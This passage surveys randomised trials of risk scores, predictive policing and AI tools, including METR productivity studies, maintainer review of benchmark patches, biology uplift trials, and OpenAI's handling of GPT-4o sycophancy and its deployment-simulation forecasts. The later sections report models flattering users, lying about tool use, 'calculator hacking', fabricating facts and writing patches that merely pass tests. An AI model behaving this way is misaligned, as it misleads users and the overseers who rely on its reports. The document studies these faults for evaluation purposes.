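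Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation, which the court calculated whether or not the judge saw it.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release without bail | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge released, PSA recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
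| Judge set bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The PSA had some influence, since disagreement fell by 5.6 percentage points. But judges set cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups, and their decisions were no more accurate with the PSA. A decision was accurate if the judge released someone who would stay out of trouble or set bail for someone who would not.

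Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the court had simply followed the PSA, it would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judges did and, for violent crime, made more errors overall. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts about each defendant and asked to decide, also set unnecessary bail more often than the judges.

This seems to contradict the results from New York and the mid-Atlantic city, partly because the studies made different comparisons. Those two held the number of people released fixed, while in Dane County the PSA recommended bail in 36% of cases and judges working alone set it in 25%. Only about 5% of defendants went on to be accused of a violent crime, so almost any system that sets bail more often will set more of it unnecessarily. Dane County's result is good evidence against following the PSA's recommendations as the county had set them up,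 but it doesn't show that judges *rank* defendants better than the PSA does. Researchers could check this by moving the PSA's cutoff until it also recommended bail in 25% of cases.

The trial's design may also have shrunk the measured effect of the PSA. The same judge decided cases with and without it, and may have learned from the printouts which facts it counted, then applied that knowledge to the cases without it. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult avoided this by randomising clinicians instead of patients. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges, built from the Dane County data, to explore how judges' biases could change the estimated effect of such a trial.

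### Final results

The final results are consistent with the interim ones. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were accused of a new crime while their cases were open. The PSA made no detectable difference to violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

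The PSA had a modest effect on decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, close to the top of the scale, 45% were released without bail when the court official saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the official did not. Most of the difference came from defendants who were given bail of $500 or less.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The first is that the PSA didn't predict well in Dane County. Defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores.

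The second is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but not if required to pay a small bail. The other 95% would behave the same either way. If the PSA changed the bail decision in 10% of cases, without picking out the people whom bail would deter, at most about 5 defendants in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.05) would behave differently. A trial of this size could not detect that, even if every change were for the better.

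The interim data are consistent with this explanation. In Imai, Jiang and colleagues' counts, 29% of defendants released without bail were later accused of a new crime, compared with 30% of those with bail of up to $1,000. Judges probably set bail for riskier people, so these figures alone can't rule out some deterrent effect.

A risk score also doesn't identify whom bail would help. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide defendants into four groups: those who wouldn't offend either way, those who would offend either way, those who would offend only without bail, and those who would offend only with it (perhaps because they lost their job after a few weeks in jail). Defendants who would offend either way and those who would offend only without bail are both high risk if released without it, so a perfect risk score would rate them alike, though bail helps only with the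 latter. The mortality score in the MARS-ED trial had a similar limitation.

Dane County decided to end randomisation four years before the final summary of these results came out. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the court would receive the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

### The same score in other counties

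One county is too few to judge a tool used in dozens of places. Imai, Shin and colleagues also report a randomised trial of the PSA covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there made their first decision from paper files, without a hearing. They were much harsher than the PSA, whereas judges in Dane County had been more lenient than it. Cases in which the PSA recommended release but the judge required cash bail made up 52.7% of all cases when judges did not see the PSA, and 46.1% when they did.

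Total disagreement fell by about 6 percentage points in Utah, almost the same as in Dane County, but the practical effect was different. The share of Utah defendants released without bail rose from 18% to 24%. The PSA seems to move judges slightly towards its recommendations, which makes harsh judges more lenient and may make lenient ones stricter. A county therefore needs to know how its judges decide now before it can predict even the direction of the effect.

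Whether Utah's judges decided better with the PSA depends on how harmful one considers cash bail, which is a value judgement that a larger trial wouldn't settle. Imai, Shin and colleagues tried many ways of weighting the possible harms and found that the PSA generally looks better the more weight is given to the harm of setting bail.

The timing of a score can also limit its effect. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the research organisation MDRC found that most changes in release conditions came at a step before staff had completed the PSA report. The PSA could therefore have had only a small effect on how judges set conditions there, however accurate it was.

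### Replacing judges and advising them

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compare different things.

| Study | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| New York simulation | Algorithm in place of judges, same number jailed | Up to 24.7% less crime |
| Angelova and colleagues | Judges overruling an algorithm, against the algorithm alone, same number released | Misconduct 2.4 points higher with overrides |
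| Virginia | Sentencing with a score, against sentencing without it | No clear fall in reoffending or incarceration |
| Dane County | Judge with a score, against judge without it | No detectable change in crime or missed court dates |

The first two rows give estimates of what an algorithm could do if courts obeyed it, and the last two show what happened when courts were free to ignore its advice. In Dane County, seeing the PSA removed 5.6 of the 30.1 percentage points of disagreement, a little under a fifth. By a rough calculation, the 24.7% reduction estimated for New York would have been 4.6% if judges there had moved as little towards their algorithm and the benefit had shrunk in proportion.

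Applied to Dane County's 27% rate of new crime, that would be a fall of 1.2 percentage points. By the formula given earlier, a trial would need about 20,000 defendants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, and the interim data covered 1,891 in total. So even if the simulation were exactly right about its own algorithm, a trial like Dane County's would probably not detect the effect. By the same reasoning, the 24.7% was not a useful forecast for a court that planned to use an algorithm only to advise its judges.

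The algorithms and the decisions differed too. New York's algorithm was a machine-learning model trained on local cases, while the PSA uses the same point system in every jurisdiction. The New York simulation also assumed that defendants would be either released or jailed, and a person in jail can't miss court. In Dane County the choice was between a promise to appear in court and cash bail, and many defendants paid the bail and went home, so they could still miss court.

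Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, in which the same algorithm replaces judges in a simulation and then advises them in a trial in the same city. New York would be a good place for it, since Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge support from the Criminal Justice Agency, a local non-profit, for building an algorithm for the city. Before the trial, researchers could use old records to forecast its effect depending on how often judges follow the algorithm's advice. Afterwards, they could see which forecast came closest.

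### Predicting where crime will happen

Police forces use similar methods to predict places instead of people. A program uses past crime reports to mark small areas on a map where crime is most likely, and officers patrol those areas when they have time. Developers can score the predictions by counting how many later crimes happened inside the marked areas.

That test uses *recorded* crime, which depends partly on where the police are. If officers spend more time on a marked street, they may record drug offences there that they would have missed elsewhere, which makes the prediction look more accurate. They may also deter burglars, which makes the prediction look less accurate. Using crimes that victims report, such as car theft, reduces the first problem but not the second.

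Two field trials tested whether the maps reduced crime. For *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) worked with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. In Los Angeles, random assignment determined whether officers patrolled areas chosen that day by an algorithm or by the department's own crime analysts. Across the two sites, 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime occurred in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts'. In Los Angeles, patrols using the algorithm's maps were associated with an average 7.4% fall in crime, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

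The better predictions are a more secure result than the 7.4%, which depends on how crime varied with the time officers spent in the marked areas. Officers chose how long to spend there, and they may have had more time to patrol on days when there was less crime anyway. Some of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the software.

In Shreveport, Louisiana, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) randomised police districts instead of days. Their *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* found no statistically significant difference in property crime between districts that received the predictions and districts that policed as usual. The trial had only a handful of districts, so it could have missed a worthwhile effect. It was also a weak test of what the predictions could achieve, because the districts didn't carry out the planned response consistently.

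The trials also used predictions differently. Los Angeles officers got new maps every day and were told to patrol the marked areas, while Shreveport's commanders got monthly forecasts and had to work out a strategy. The Los Angeles program may therefore have been useful despite the null result in Shreveport, but other police forces with accurate maps won't necessarily reduce crime.

Even in Los Angeles, the police didn't always cooperate with prediction software. The sociologist Sarah Brayne did fieldwork among officers using PredPol, and Pruss reports that some of them stalled or obscured the data because they feared that managers would use the system to monitor them. A trial that records only the maps and the crime figures would miss this, so researchers also need to track where officers went.

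## Experiments with people using AI for programming and laboratory work

Researchers have run randomised trials on software projects and in a biology laboratory to measure how much language models help programmers and laboratory workers. In both main trials, the models helped less than experts had forecast.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, ran a field experiment between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush et al., *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

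Each programmer listed real jobs they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each job. They completed 246 jobs, averaging about two hours each. For the jobs with AI, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they had listed the jobs beforehand, AI couldn't inflate the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several, as it can in trials that count lines of code or code changes.

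| | Effect of AI on time per job |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, although the programmers had expected it to take 76. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time is 2% to 39%.

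The programmers could choose not to use the AI, so if they had judged well when it would help, having access to it should hardly have slowed them down. Their forecasts of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. Some may also have accepted working more slowly with AI because it was easier.

Screen recordings show that with AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues think the AI lacked unwritten knowledge that the programmers had built up over years. In an earlier experiment, AI made programmers 56% faster at building a simple web server from scratch.

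The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, used by people who knew their code extremely well. The estimate was also imprecise. The raw difference was 34%, and the researchers adjusted it to 19% because the jobs done with AI happened to be harder. One participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The same participant had kept some jobs out of the study because they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

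### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

This reluctance became a much bigger problem in the follow-up, a larger experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were now 18% faster with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new participants were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower).

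METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. Others submitted jobs but didn't finish those assigned by coin flip to be done without AI, and one participant finished none of the jobs in that group.

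Suppose a programmer has 100 jobs, each of which would take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30, so the average saving is 18.5%. If the programmer keeps the 30 jobs where AI helps most out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Recruiting more programmers who do the same would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. This resembles the selective-labels problem, since nobody knows how long the withheld jobs would have taken in the trial.

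METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so part of the reluctance may be due to the lower pay rather than better AI. Time was also hard to measure, because a programmer who starts an AI agent and works on something else while it runs can't easily say how long the first job took. The error could go in either direction.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated what the speed-up might have been if the trial had included the missing jobs and programmers. Using assumptions chosen to favour a large speed-up, it arrived at about 20%, compared with 6% overall in the trial. Its author did not offer the 20% as a best guess, though even that could be too low for programmers who rely most heavily on AI.

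### Measurements with newer models

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving everyone AI and comparing two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

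The pilot didn't require anyone to give up AI or let anyone withhold a task, but it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also covered a single task with an easily measured result, which is closer to a benchmark than to maintaining a million lines of old code.

Surveys cover a wider range of work. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had increased the value of what they produced, and the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times. These answers may be unreliable, because the programmers in the 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

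The survey asked about value because AI also changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand, a 20-fold speed-up. But if the chart is worth only as much as two hours of the researcher's usual work, the researcher would never have built it without AI, and AI has only doubled the value of that hour.

METR also spent 11 weeks assessing whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The assessment was not an experiment.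 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Each of these newer measurements has serious weaknesses, but they all suggest a speed-up, and METR already thought one was likely in early 2026. None of them gives a reliable figure for how much time a current model saves an experienced programmer on ordinary work.

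### Code that passes its tests but fails review

In early 2025, leading models solved 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Its automated grader runs tests on each model's proposed code change, or patch. On a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the main code.

A maintainer may reject a patch that passes its tests, because tests check only the behaviour someone thought to test. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A model could add a special case for the one date in the bug report, and the test for that date would pass. A maintainer would reject the patch because the program would still crash on 29 February in other leap years. Maintainers also reject working code that is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions.

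METR (2026) measured the disagreement directly. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from five models, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for maintainers rejecting acceptable work, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

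After this adjustment, the models' pass rate was 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these differences imply roughly the following results for every 100 attempts:

| | Patches accepted |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | 58 |
| Maintainers | 23 |
| Maintainers, adjusted for their strictness with human patches | 34 |

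Only the judge changes in this paired comparison, so harder problems or a different model can't explain the gap. It isn't a full test of deployment, though, because the problems were old, the maintainers knew nothing would be merged, and they couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally revise a patch after a reviewer objects. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could fix many of the rejected patches.

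Automated grading can also be too harsh. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

The adjusted gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but this trend is weak. When METR included only models that had been the best on the benchmark at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only fault was poor quality and fewer that failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in quality.

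The maintainer study doesn't cover current models, but a more recent test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that high benchmark scores still don't guarantee acceptable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. A model that falls short of that standard can still save its user a lot of time.

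### Uplift studies in biology

AI companies and governments worry that language models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Written tests were somewhat reassuring at first, because models that knew less than experts seemed unlikely to be much use. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A high score on such a test still doesn't show that a beginner could use the answers.

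An uplift study addresses this by measuring how much access to a model improves people's performance. The comparison group can normally use the internet, because the risk comes from what the model adds to information anyone can already find. If beginners succeed just as often with a search engine, the model adds little danger for that task, even if its answers are impressive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks chosen to represent skills needed to build a virus. The models ran without the safety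 classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. The investigators made assumptions when planning the trial and separately collected forecasts from subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events).

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
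|---|---|---|
| Investigators' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the language-model group succeeded. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

With so few successes, the result is compatible with models being useless or quite helpful. The forecasters expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the confidence interval. The trial is evidence against their forecast of a 15-percentage-point rise, since a rough interval for the difference runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 6. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but the evidence that they overestimated the *relative* benefit of AI is much weaker.

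Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with access to them completed more of the intermediate steps, and 69% succeeded at one core task, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059). In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

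By contrast, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on written and computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than a threefold increase. The paper describes beginners with access as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) because it reports a ratio of odds.

These two studies had different participants and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect less benefit in the laboratory. Laboratory work requires manual skill, and both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Beginners may also fail to recognise a wrong answer or not know what to ask next, much like members of the public who used medical chatbots.

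### Results that arrive after newer models

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the trial a snapshot of mid-2025 abilities. Participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through the eight-week trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The paper appeared six months after the last session, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models.

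Companies have far less time for testing before a release than Active Site's trial took. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days of capability testing before its release, about a quarter of the time that Active Site's participants spent in the laboratory. Recruitment, ethics approval and pilot work take much longer still. The trial needed four people's dedicated work for over a year and cost $1.9 million, according to one of its authors, writing for METR (2026).

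That author proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside quicker benchmark tests of each new model. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once a team has recruited participants. Repeated trials could also show whether higher written scores lead to more success in the laboratory, but they would need to be larger. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate would take about 320 people per group by the formula given earlier, roughly four times as many as Active Site had.

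A six-month delay may be tolerable if a company can strengthen its safeguards after release. It is much more dangerous if anyone can download the model's files, because the company can't take back the copies.

Users change over time, as models do. Everyone in Active Site's trial had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. More practice might have helped them. But people who used the models more weren't clearly more successful, and between the second and eighth weeks, the group with access became less convinced that the models were useful. The trial is too small to show how a beginner with a year's practice would do.

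A null result for beginners is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot errors and ask better questions. In a small written exercise that Anthropic ran in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even their best plans were not fully workable. The exercise didn't test whether they could carry out the plans. The laboratory trial also can't rule out risks from autonomous agents, because an AI operating automated equipment wouldn't depend on a beginner's questions or manual skill.

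## Forecasting a language model's behaviour before release and checking it afterwards

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

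### An update that passed its tests

The update had gone through several checks before release, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what they found.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some said it felt "slightly" off |
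| Test for sycophancy | The release process didn't include one |

The trial was an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. Although it was a prospective test on real people, it missed the problem because OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People often like being agreed with, so these measures are poor proxies for whether an answer was good for them.

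The update had also added users' thumbs ratings to the reward signals used in training. The trial therefore partly measured the same kind of approval that the model had just been trained to win. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI gave more weight to good figures than to its testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' warning was vague. Some worried about tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. A specific test for sycophancy would have been easier to act on, and OpenAI had reason to write one because its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

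Within two days of full release, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had exposed ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI also recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release. These changes should catch sycophancy if it returns, but the next problem may be one nobody has thought to test for.

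### Replaying old conversations

One way to look for unforeseen faults is to have the new model answer messages that people have really sent. OpenAI calls its version of this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. **Sample.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
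2. **Regenerate.** Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. **Audit.** Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list.
4. **Freeze.** Fix a set of grading instructions for each fault, count how often it occurs, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. **Compare.** After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and see how close the forecasts were.

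Suppose someone asked the old model to look up last Tuesday's exchange rate. The new model gets the same request, with the same conversation before it, and the grader checks whether the model looked up the rate or only claimed to. No user sees the reply, just as doctors don't see the output in a hospital's silent trial. Unlike a silent trial, the simulation uses stored conversations, so it can't show how the user would have responded.

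The notation r(X→Y) means the rate of a fault when model X replies to conversations that began with model Y, and r(X) means model X's rate in real use. For example, r(5.4→5.2) was the forecast of r(5.4) before GPT-5.4's release, because GPT-5.2 was the preceding model in the study.

To score a forecast, Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

error = max(forecast ÷ observed, observed ÷ forecast)

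The error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. If a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. A ratio suits rare faults because a forecast of 2 is badly wrong if the true figure is 40, even though the two differ by less than 0.05 percentage points. When a fault never appears, the researchers add half an occurrence to the count to avoid dividing by zero.

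### The GPT-5.4 test

The main test covered 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. An OpenAI model graded the replies. The researchers then compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. The sample included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

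The table shows six of the 20 results, chosen to include the best and worst forecasts.

| Occurrences per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
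| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times as common as forecast. Both calculator hacking and lying about tools roughly tripled with the new model, but the simulation predicted the rise in lying almost exactly and completely missed the rise in calculator hacking. A developer who relied on the simulation would have been warned about the lying but falsely reassured about calculator hacking.

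Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used "challenging prompts", a set of conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already ran these before releases, but only for nine kinds of disallowed content. The other assumed that every fault would be exactly as common as in the previous model.

The simulation was best at predicting whether the rate of a kind of disallowed content would rise or fall. Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), there were 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while forecasts based on the difficult prompts were correct in seven (54%). The forum post for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents these percentages as results for GPT-5.4, which accounts for only four of the 13 cases.

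That comparison overstates the simulation's advantage for two reasons. First, three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change and the researchers counted it as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. Second, the comparison includes only faults that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody can know before release which faults those will be. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the difficult prompts 16 times (59%).

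Overall, the simulation did not beat assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule gives most weight to common faults, and the simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out its better forecast for lying about tools. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, but even without that fault the simulation would only have come close to matching the simpler method.

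For eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the simpler method, which always predicts no change. This comparison favours the simulation, because a method that predicts no change is bound to do badly on faults selected for having changed. The result still shows that the simulation predicted some real changes.

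The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across the three releases. The correlation is this high mostly because some faults are a hundred times as common as others, and the old rates also reflect those differences. Based on the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

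### Forecasts revised after release

The GPT-5.4 test was only partly prospective. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By then people had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks, but the researchers say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. They later corrected two errors that had favoured the simulation, both in the figures for the simpler methods.

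The table gives the probability that the simulation would do at least this well by luck if it were no better than the simpler method.

| Forecasts | Compared with previous rates | Compared with difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

OpenAI could have used only the forecasts in the first row when deciding whether to release GPT-5.4, and those didn't clearly beat either method. The researchers write that the final result against difficult prompts should not count as confirmatory. Improving the simulation before seeing the outcomes was reasonable, but the improved version now needs to be tested on forecasts it makes before a release.

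### Errors from the environment and from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs, or because people's conversations have changed since the old model was in use. The first is an environment error and the second a conversation error. Williams and colleagues separated them after release by also running GPT-5.4 on its own recent conversations. The ratio of forecast to observed rate then splits into two parts:

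r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket compares old and new conversations in the same simulated environment, so it measures the conversation error. The second compares simulation and real use for the same model and period, so it measures the environment error. These errors can partly cancel. If the simulated environment halves the rate of a fault and the older conversations multiply it by 1.6, the forecast is 0.8 of the true rate, which makes the forecasting method look more accurate than it is.

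The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. A similarly mundane problem, a change of image format, caused the kidney ultrasound model to fail its silent trial.

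Conversation errors may be harder to remove. Among the earlier models, the rate of a fault often varied more from week to week within one model than from one model to the next. Using only the most recent conversations might help, but some of the variation could come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during those weeks.

A developer can estimate the environment error before release by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5, with a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as dishonesty. OpenAI also based its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, on the difference between two simulations, r(5.6→5.5) and r(5.5→5.5). Taking the difference cancels any environment error that affects both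 models equally.

The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that harmful replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI called a change significant if one that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, and it didn't adjust for testing many faults at once. Up to one in ten of the faults that hadn't changed could therefore have appeared to change.

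OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. This problem is often hard to avoid when a company is improving its method, but the company could keep the old version running until the outcomes are known.

### Searching for new faults

The audit in the third step might have caught something like the GPT-4o problem, but the evidence for it so far is one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it when they later ran the audit on a simulation of that model. But they already knew the fault was there, and it was fairly common.

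The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculate that any new kind occurring more than about once in 35,000 replies would probably have appeared in their sample at least ten times. They assume that the audit always detects misbehaviour that appears ten times, which is a strong assumption based on one success.

The withdrawn GPT-4o update would make a good second test. OpenAI could replay conversations from early April 2025 with that model and give the new replies to an auditor who hasn't been told about sycophancy. Flattery often shows in a single reply, so the replies should contain plenty of it. But the auditor would have to recognise it as a fault, which the users in the A/B test did not do.

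### Agents and their tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can act. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Testing it on a copy is safer, but the original systems may have changed and be impossible to recreate exactly.

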